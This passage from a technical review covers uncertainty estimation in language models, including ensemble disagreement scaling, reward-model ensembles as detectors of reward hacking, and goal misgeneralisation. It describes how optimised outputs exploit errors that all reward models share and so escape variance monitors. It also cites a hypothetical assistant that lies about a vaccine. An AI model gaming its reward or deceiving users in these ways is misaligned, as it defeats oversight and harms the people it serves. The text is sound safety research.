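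The formulas raise doubts about the interpretation. The epistemic score equals $1/(\bar z + 1)$, where $\bar z$ is the mean of the $K$ largest logits, so it ranks tokens exactly as that mean does. It is similar to maximum logit, which can help with unfamiliar inputs but detected errors less well than MSP in image classifiers. The aleatoric score doesn't match the model's own probabilities. For logits of 20 and 18, the softmax gives the first token a much higher probability than the second. The Dirichlet distribution, however, has a mean of only 0.53 for the first token, and the aleatoric score is 0.68, almost the maximum for two options (0.69), as if the tokens were tied.

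#### Whether ordinary training produces evidence

LLaMA-2 was not trained to output evidence, and adding a constant to every logit leaves its loss unchanged. Ma's team acknowledge this but argue that gradient descent still constrains the logits. They rewrite the cross-entropy loss as an evidential loss plus two terms that they interpret as a penalty on large logits.

The rewriting is correct algebra, so it can't make the loss reward anything that the original didn't. If the same constant is added to every logit, the extra terms exactly cancel any change in the evidential part. The gradient for each logit is $p_k - y_k$, and these values sum to zero over the vocabulary, so a small training step applied directly to the logits would not change their average.

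In a real network, training changes shared weights, so the level of the logits can shift as a side effect. This level may be related to how familiar a passage is, but that has to be tested for each model. Even a perfect count of similar training examples would not measure truth, because a popular misconception can appear in the training data thousands of times.

### What separately trained language models reveal

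An ensemble of models can expose errors that one model repeats, provided the other members don't make them too. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much of a language model's avoidable error shows up as disagreement, and how this changes as models grow.

#### Visible and invisible loss

A language model's average cross-entropy loss has a floor, $E$, because even a perfect predictor could not know every next word. The rest is reducible loss. For an ensemble of $S$ members with average loss $\bar L$, the reducible loss splits into two parts:

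$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{\big(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}\big)}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{\big(L_{\text{ens}} - E\big)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Here $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of the members' pooled prediction. For example, if the floor is 0.30, the members' average loss is 0.60 and the ensemble's loss is 0.57, then the visible part is 0.03 and the invisible part is 0.27. Disagreement accounts for 10% of the reducible loss in this case. The invisible part includes the error the members share, as in the earlier identity for squared error.

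To pool the predictions, the team average the members' log-probabilities and rescale so that the resulting probabilities sum to one. The visible part is the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to the members' predictions. A monitor can compute this for any text without knowing which token is correct. For two members with predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.067, close to the mutual information score of 0.063.

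The team treat the reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty, but the two are exactly equal only if the model is calibrated. In tests on 45 public models, correcting the probabilities reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. This suggests that the models are well calibrated on ordinary text, although a more flexible correction might have found larger errors.

#### How the two parts shrink

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared several families of public models and trained small character-level models of their own. Members of most families differed only in their random seeds, but the Qwen pairs combined models from two generations. They measured disagreement on web text from August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data.

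Both parts of the loss fell roughly as powers of the number of parameters $N$, disagreement as $N^{-\gamma}$ and the invisible loss as $N^{-\alpha}$. The last column extrapolates to models with a trillion parameters, and its range reflects uncertainty about the floor.

| Family | Disagreement exponent $\gamma$ | Invisible loss exponent $\alpha$ | Projected visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
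| DataDecide, C4 data | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character-level | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

The exponents depend somewhat on which models the fit includes. Pythia's disagreement exponent was 0.138 when the fit also included its two smallest sizes. The total reducible loss, fitted separately, had exponents of 0.19 to 0.31 in the public families.

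With the Qwen exponents, a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 24% and invisible loss by 47%, so a visible share of 10% would grow to about 14%. Larger models disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of the remaining error. Even at a trillion parameters, most of the reducible loss is projected to remain invisible.

Whether the share grows depends on the floor, which nobody can measure directly. The team estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any tested model reached. The share grows throughout this range, but in the public families it would shrink if the floor were below about 0.14 to 0.20. The projections also go far beyond the data, since the largest models in the fits had about 14 billion parameters.

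More training data changed the disagreement between seeds surprisingly little. In the character-level models, it was nearly flat once training exceeded 25 bytes of text per parameter, so disagreement doesn't behave like a simple measure of how much data a model has seen. As models grew, disagreement fell more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict, which may explain why it fell so slowly overall.

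#### Ranking individual predictions

A monitor also has to identify which predictions are likely to be bad. To test this, Ravanbakhsh's team estimated the reducible loss at each token by comparing the models with a stronger reference model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the smaller Qwen models. At the largest public sizes, disagreement predicted reducible loss better than a single model's entropy, explaining 54% of the variation for Qwen and 35% for Delphi, compared with 10% and 12% for entropy. In the small character-level models, entropy was the better predictor.

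Entropy is high wherever many continuations are reasonable, so these results support using disagreement with the reference model to distinguish such cases from gaps in what the model has learned. But the test can't detect mistakes that both models make.

#### An ensemble or one larger model

As models grow, disagreement between ensemble members falls more slowly than the loss reduction from using a larger model, so the fitted laws predict that an ensemble eventually beats a single model with the same total budget. Most of the language model ensembles tested still lost to the larger model, and Abe and colleagues had found that a larger image classifier could match an ensemble. Two Pythia models are predicted to overtake one twice as large at between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member, a range too wide to guide a decision. Some ensembles were already ahead on specialised text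 such as chess games and chemical formulas, where disagreement was higher.

### Cheaper ensembles and lost disagreement

Developers could save money by training one model part of the way and then making copies that continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their character-level models. The copies saw the same remaining data in different orders. If the shared part of training is a fraction $s$ of the total, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate models, was approximately

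$$0.857 \, s^{0.445}$$

Sharing the first 10% of training between models removes about 31% of their disagreement, and sharing the first half removes 63%. For a pair of models, sharing half the training saves only a quarter of the computation, so it is a poor trade for a monitor. The formula applies only within the tested range, since it gives a loss of 86% at $s = 1$, where the models are identical and the true loss is 100%.

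Copies that branch late disagree less because their weights stay close to the same solution, much like those of the thinned networks in dropout sampling. When two copies branched very early, the correlation between their final weights was between 0.37 and 0.58. When they shared the first 62.5% of training, it was at least 0.94.

Penalizing the copies in the ensemble for making similar predictions increased their disagreement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the individual copies worse, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit to the ensemble. Much of the extra disagreement was therefore error introduced by the penalty.

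#### Adapter ensembles

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, further reduces the resources an ensemble needs. It freezes a trained weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A LoRA ensemble consists of several of these corrections, called adapters, trained separately on the same frozen model.

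In the tests by Ravanbakhsh's team, pairs of adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs of full copies that branched from the same late checkpoint. Those copies disagreed only about 25% to 38% as much as independent models, so the adapters would have disagreed about 6% to 19% as much as independent models. Even when the rank was increased to half the model's width, the adapters disagreed less than half as much as full copies. The team also trained the adapters with different optimiser settings, so the adapters' restricted form may not be the only cause.

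Other researchers have reported good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification. The results don't necessarily conflict, because that work compared the adapters with other models fine-tuned from a shared base. An adapter ensemble can show uncertainty about what the fine-tuning data imply, but its members all inherit the frozen base model's mistakes.

#### Small draft models

Some systems already run a small "draft" model alongside a large one. The small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together, which speeds up generation. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several drafts to estimate the large model's uncertainty. If draft $k$ predicts $q_k$, the drafts' average is $\bar q$ and the large model's prediction is $p$, their score is

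$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, \bar q) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term on the right is the mutual information score of the drafts, and the second is their distance from the large model. In theory, $p$ is an average over many plausible versions of the large model, but the team approximate this average with one trained substitute. If two drafts predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) and the large model predicts (0.5, 0.5), the terms are 0.06 and 0.13.

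The method assumes that the drafts vary in the same way as plausible versions of the large model. This assumption is risky because the second term also rises when the large model is right about something the small models never learned.

Park's team had no true values for the large model's uncertainty, so they simulated them by adding random noise to the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Training each draft on a different part of the data reduced the error against these simulated values by 38% compared with untrained drafts. The training also improved calibration, but it didn't help to find wrong answers to mathematics problems. AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones, and 0.782 with a method that ran noisy copies of the large model.

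The computation saved depends on the size of the draft models. Six one-billion-parameter draft models plus one pass through the large model took 58% of the computation of three passes through the large model, and achieved an AUROC of 0.778. Six three-billion-parameter draft models took 8% more computation than those three passes.

### Combining several scores

Since no single score is best on every task, a monitor can combine them. Bouchard and Chauhan use a weighted average of token-probability, repeated-answer and judge scores:

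$$s = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \geq 0, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

They chose the weights that gave the best AUROC on a set of answers already graded as right or wrong. With Gemini's answers, the combination ranked first or second by AUROC on four of six question sets. When they tuned the weights for F1 instead, the combination beat the best repeated-answer score on mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.58) but did worse on one set of factual questions (0.49 against 0.53).

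A larger study used newer models and more flexible ways of combining scores. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested two Gemini 2.5 models and two versions of GPT-4o on short questions, code and long factual answers. They trained four kinds of combination, including logistic regression and random forests. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 model-dataset pairs.

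Combining scores gave consistent but often small gains over the best single score. For code, AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.02, reaching 0.85 to 0.89. The team used their test results to pick both the best single score and the best combination, but in practice an engineer would have to choose both in advance.

Combining scores requires little labelled data. Gains appeared with as few as 100 graded answers, and the performance of logistic regression usually levelled off after 200 to 300. A combination trained on one dataset and applied to another in the same field still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases.

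Most of the benefit of combining scores came from sampling several responses per prompt, ten in this study. Combinations that used only the text of the responses did nearly as well as those that also used token probabilities. Combining several token-probability scores from a single response helped little, so a monitor that can't generate the extra responses gains little from combining scores.

Long answers remained difficult. The team split each answer into about 32 claims and scored each one. On questions about rivers, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.713 for GPT-4o and 0.686 for GPT-4o-mini, well below the results for code.

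Training on graded examples gives a combined scorer some outside information, which answers part of the objection from Tiejin Chen's team. The scorer can learn, for example, that agreement is a weaker sign of correctness when token probabilities are low. But its inputs still come from the language model. If a false answer and a true one have the same token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence, the scorer gives them the same score, however many graded examples it has learned from.

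## Disagreement among reward models as a sign of reward hacking

A reward model is another scorer trained on human judgements. But developers use its scores to train a second model, and that training changes the outputs the reward model scores.

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. If it gives the two responses scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

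$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_2 - r_1)}$$

so a lead of 2 points means a probability of 0.88. Developers then use the finished reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model's weights so that its responses score higher.

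Either method can produce outputs that score high but are not good, because every reward model makes errors and searching for high scores tends to find them. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward overoptimisation.

Ensemble variance might reveal reward hacking. An output that exploits one reward model's error may not exploit the errors of others, so its scores would vary across the ensemble. But reward models can also disagree about a correct answer. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and got widely different scores for a correct answer about who created Superman. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that an output is a hack.

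### Why optimisation is a harder test than monitoring

An ordinary monitor scores whatever outputs arrive, whereas optimisation selects outputs because they score high, so it favours overrated ones. Suppose 32 responses are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A response picked at random has an average error of zero, but the highest-scoring one is overrated by about 2.1 on average.

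Reinforcement learning also moves outputs away from the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how this affects the scores. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses, and counted a new response as supported if every token in it was possible according to that model. They compared the reward model's preferences with those of a stronger reference model. The two agreed on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones (guessing would give 50%). Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. This directly tests a way to detect unreliable rewards, but it uses the unfamiliarity of a response as the signal rather than disagreement among reward models.

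Researchers studying reward model ensembles usually test whether training with an ensemble produces a better language model, not whether disagreement among its members reveals reward hacking. An ensemble can reduce hacking without detecting it, because averaging five scores weakens an exploit that works on only one member, even if nobody computes the variance.

### Three ways to combine the members

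Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of an ensemble into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda \, \frac{1}{k} \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The third rule subtracts the ensemble variance multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. The table shows the results of applying the rules to three outputs with $\lambda = 0.5$.

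| Output | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.007 | 1.997 |
| B | 6, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The mean ranks B above A because one member gives B a 6. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank A above B. Suppose C is an exploit that every member overrates. All three rules rank it first, and because its scores have zero variance, a monitor that used variance would treat it as more trustworthy than A or B. The members share this error, and training actively searches for such errors.

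The rules also need scores that are comparable between members. Reward model training depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a member could add 10 to all its scores for a prompt without changing its rankings. If the third member did this, A would score (2.0, 2.1, 11.9) and B would score (6, 2, 11). The variance penalty would then rank B higher, at −0.4 against −5.4, and the minimum would be 2 for both. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

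### Tests from 2022 and 2023

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether ensemble variance tracks error. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model to judge summaries, giving each copy a different randomly initialized final layer and a random half of the data. To measure the ensembles' true errors, they first trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its probabilities as the truth, and used them to label the ensembles' training data.

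In Gleave and Irving's ensembles of reward models, the rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They calculated that variance explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Using variance to choose which comparisons people should label was no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. No language model was trained against these ensembles, so the study tested only passive detection of errors.

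#### An ensemble that reduced hacking

Coste and colleagues optimised against their ensembles. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with seven billion parameters to label preferences and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The five members of each ensemble differed only in their random seeds.

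In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the stand-in's final score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. With those labels, averaging the ensemble's scores eventually led to hacking, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced hacking but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point. Preventing hacking with a single reward model required a KL penalty 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

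The team also tracked ensemble variance during reinforcement learning. When the reward was the ensemble mean, variance nearly tripled without flipped labels and rose about 2.5-fold with them. With flipped labels and a variance penalty of 0.1, it rose by only about 20%.

A monitor could use a rise in variance like the one under the mean, but that rise is an average over many outputs and doesn't show that variance separates the hacked ones from the rest. The small rise under the penalty is harder to interpret because, once variance is part of the reward, training favours outputs with low variance, including exploits like C. Low variance is then partly a result of training and no longer independent evidence that the outputs are good.

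#### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with a larger set of reward models. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, as in the other study.

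Separate pretraining made ensembles more useful. In best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data made these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the members' errors. An evaluator not trained on those data detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

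Some exploits got through even the separately pretrained ensembles:

- For a helpful assistant, about half the outputs became lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Lists made up about 8% of the preferred responses in the human data, and about 8% of the rejected ones.
- Summaries trained for overall quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text.
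- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation can push outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout sampling to have the same weakness. Grefsrud's team found similar agreement among networks on inputs far from their training data.

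### Cheaper ensembles and a different use of variance

Fine-tuning several large reward models takes a lot of memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four cheaper sources of uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model
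- an ensemble of LoRA adapters
- dropout sampling just before the final layer
- a single linear layer with an approximate Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty

Each method gives each response a reward and an interval around it. A preference counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. For example, rewards of 3 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 0.5 give a confident preference, but 3 ± 1.5 and 1 ± 1.5 do not. The ranking score used to compare the methods rises with confident correct preferences and falls with confident wrong ones.

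The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on one of three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model had already learned from about 26 million preference comparisons. With a general-purpose starting model, adapters and dropout did better. Many earlier studies used general-purpose models, so their uncertainty estimates were probably worse than they needed to be.

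This comparison tested how well the methods detect wrong preferences in a fixed test set. It included no optimisation, so the results don't show which method would best detect outputs that training had selected for their high scores.

Banerjee and colleagues use variance to limit how much training changes a language model. Their method multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward, so the model can change its behaviour more freely where the reward models agree. In their simulated example, a choice among three options where the worst had the least certain reward, ordinary optimisation did worse than choosing at random in 39% of trials, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware version.

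They also prove that the method lowers the risk of producing a model worse than the original. The proof assumes that reward errors average to zero and are independent between responses, which excludes systematic exploits. For example, output C has zero variance, so the KL penalty vanishes and nothing stops the language model from producing C every time. The method reduces harm from random errors in the reward, but it does not detect hacking.

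### One formula behind the three rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like unrelated choices, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one idea. They treat the reward of an output as a probability distribution $p$, such as the spread of an ensemble's scores. They then imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The worst case for the language model is

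$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the result is close to the mean. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary can put almost all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is close to the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. The table shows the results of the full formula and the variance version for output B, whose scores were 6, 2 and 1.

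| $\beta$ | Full formula | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −20.3 |

The penalty of 0.5 in the earlier example corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and gives B a reward of 0.67, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this excess pessimism but still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because five or so scores are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution.

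Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting the variance penalty from the KL penalty that training already uses, so developers have one less number to tune. For the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste's team used, this would give a variance penalty of 50, but the team used 0.1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two penalties don't have to be linked and that their default requires well-calibrated variances. They did not test this default in training.

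The derivation clarifies how to reduce reward hacking but does not help detect it. The full formula gives output C a reward of 5 for any value of $\beta$, because every member scores it 5 and the adversary can only reweight the members' scores.

### What correlated evaluators can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, address detection more directly. Suppose each of $J$ evaluators has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two evaluators have an average correlation of $\rho$. If the evaluators use comparable scales, then

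$$\text{error variance of the mean} = \sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho \right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2 \, \frac{J-1}{J} (1 - \rho)$$

The variance of the mean and the disagreement always add up to $\sigma^2$, as in the earlier identity for squared error. With four evaluators and $\sigma^2 = 1$, uncorrelated errors give a variance of 0.25 in the mean and a disagreement of 0.75. At a correlation of 0.9, the figures are 0.925 and 0.075. Evaluators can therefore disagree less because shared errors make up more of the total variance.

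Variance can't reveal an error that all the evaluators share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the evaluators' scores alone can either. Detecting such an error requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer, a human judgement or signs of hacking in the language model's internal activity, which the next section covers.

#### How many independent opinions a panel contains

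Correlation also limits the benefit of adding evaluators. In terms of error variance, a panel of $J$ is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. If additional evaluators were equally correlated, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8.

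This affects how much a search can inflate the reward. Under the paper's assumptions about the errors, the best of $K$ candidates is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v \ln K}$ on average, where $v$ is the error variance of the combined score. For 32 candidates and an error variance of $\sigma^2 = 1$ per evaluator, the limit is 2.63 with one evaluator and 1.32 with four independent ones. If the four are equivalent to only 1.5 independent evaluators, the limit is 2.15.

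A small test compared ways of combining the scores of five reward models, which were used to choose among 32 answers from a small language model for each of 120 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, while selecting by the minimum score or with a variance penalty gave a correct answer for 13 each. Using all five reward models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average for a single model and reduced the inflation of the winning score. Combining the models thus reduced reward hacking slightly, but the minimum and the variance penalty had no clear advantage over the mean.

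The mathematics problems had known answers to check against, but for open-ended writing the outside evidence would often have to come from another model, which may also be unreliable. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate reference models and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Cautious training that may increase later hacking

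Developers sometimes train a language model on a fixed set of preference pairs and then optimise it against reward models. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong penalty for departing from the original model in the first phase makes the second phase less safe. This is unexpected because the penalty should make the second phase start from more familiar outputs.

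They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, with a weak, medium or strong penalty, then optimised each against the mean score of three smaller reward models. Their damage measure adds up how much more the reward grew than accuracy on mathematics problems did. The last column is the average standard deviation of the three reward models' scores.

| Penalty in the first phase | Damage | Disagreement |
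|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.310) | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| Medium (1.000) | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| Strong (2.379) | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The evidence for this paradox is weak. Three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The second phase also used a penalty that depended on the first phase, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training. The paper also describes the gap between reward growth and accuracy growth as negative for most of the training. By its definition, that means accuracy grew more than the reward, which is the opposite of reward hacking. In the weak-penalty run the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero.

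The paper's data and proof also cast doubt on Sahoo and colleagues' explanation, which is that a stronger penalty makes the model's responses less varied and therefore easier to push into exploits. The entropy of the responses was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof in the appendix implies that a stronger penalty raises entropy or leaves it unchanged.

The results would be of limited use for detection even if the paradox were real. Disagreement rose with damage, but between the medium and strong penalties it rose by only 3% while damage more than tripled. An alarm threshold separating those two runs would have to be very precise, and small differences between reward models could easily outweigh the gap.

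## Misbehaviour without uncertainty

Exploits that fool every reward model escape disagreement scores, and other kinds of misbehaviour can also leave confidence, evidence and variance unchanged. For any of these scores to work as a general detector of misbehaviour, three things would have to be true:

1. Misbehaviour comes from something the model has not learned.
2. That gap shows in the score.
3. Nothing has shaped the score to hide the gap.

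A classifier that gives low confidence to an animal missing from its training data meets all three conditions. If any of them fails, the uncertainty score may still rise, but there is no longer a reason to expect it to.

### Sure of the wrong goal

A model can deceive someone even when it has accurate information. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that schedules meetings and has wrongly learned that they should take place in restaurants. To get a user to a restaurant, it lies about how well a vaccine works, and the user becomes sick. Such an assistant could have accurate information about the vaccine and still assign a high probability to every word of the lie, so MSP and entropy would not indicate uncertainty.

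In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen when two goals lead to the same behaviour during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that had to visit several locations in the right order learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then introduced a partner that took the worst possible order. Following a bad partner is no harder than following a good one, so the agent's action probabilities need not change.

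*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether uncertainty scores would prompt such an agent to ask for help in time. The experiments used CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels but in a random place in the test levels. Agents trained this way learn to run to the right and ignore the coin, sometimes jumping over it. When the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained on the test levels, chose its next action.

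The team computed five scores from the agent's action probabilities: MSP, maximum logit, entropy, and the probability and logit of the action it picked. They set thresholds using the training levels, such as the MSP value that 20% of training steps fell below. They then ran the agent on 1,000 test levels and compared the scores at thresholds where it asked equally often.

Asking for help improved the agent's results with all five scores, but the agent usually asked too late, at the far right wall after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the scores, probably because more of the random requests came early in the level. The scores also reacted little to the change, since a threshold that flagged 20% of training steps flagged about 20% of test steps too.

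The team also tried an anomaly detector, which measures how far an observation lies from typical training observations. It barely beat the action scores when it used raw images. When it used the agent's internal features, it did about as well as asking at random, and its requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for asking for help on the test levels, which engineers could not normally do, to see how much better such a rule could be. The rule that received the images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% against 13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The team concludes that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, which would mean that no formula applied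 to those features could react to the coin's position. The failure of one trained rule doesn't prove that conclusion, and the experiment covered one game and one training algorithm, without ensembles or dropout sampling.

In one sense the agent did lack knowledge, because nothing in its training showed whether the coin or the wall mattered. A Bayesian average over all the policies that fit the training levels would include some that go for the coin and some that go for the wall, so it would be uncertain once the coin was away from the wall. A single trained agent follows only one of these policies. A deep ensemble would help only if its members had learned different goals, and members trained alike may share the error. The robot monitor that compares slightly altered copies of one model would have the same problem, because if the model has learned to reach for the wrong object, the copies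 will probably all reach for it.

### High certainty in false answers

A language model may also give a false answer with high certainty to a question it can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They counted a model as able to answer a question if it gave the correct answer in all six attempts. Then they asked the question again after an unrelated introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Depending on the model and the certainty score used, 10% to 40% of the resulting false answers were above the threshold for high certainty.

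Unusual introductions might have caused these errors, so Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the test with 56 prompts that were worded more naturally. Even an instruction to be accurate could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. Across six models, 9% to 43% of the false answers to questions whose answers the model knew had high certainty, measured by token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy.

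These studies used the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Because the two groups overlap, some wrong answers will always count as certain, so the percentages alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct kind of error. The stronger evidence is that the same questions kept causing confident errors under different prompts. For Mistral-7B, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of confident errors from two kinds of prompt overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

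Training a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's false answers had a probability of at least 0.5. After instruction tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Size didn't help either, since a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was at least as certain of its false answers as one with nine billion.

#### Known facts that lose to a stronger association

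Newer and larger models make similar errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

For a larger test, the team wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked models which scientist each one described. They also asked about the relevant facts in separate questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each tested in two reasoning modes, chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37.2% of the time. In 36% to 80% of these errors, the model had answered both of those questions correctly.

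The higher percentages partly reflect how often the models answered the two separate questions correctly. In its low-effort mode, Gemini answered both correctly for 97% of the descriptions. It chose the wrong scientist for 2.0% of those descriptions and 19% of the rest. Missing knowledge made an error more than nine times as likely, but it was too rare to account for most of the errors.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between two associations, one that leads to the right answer and a shortcut that leads to the wrong one:

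$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \approx \frac{\pi_{\text{shortcut}}}{\pi_{\text{correct}}} \cdot \frac{q_{\text{shortcut}}}{q_{\text{correct}}}$$

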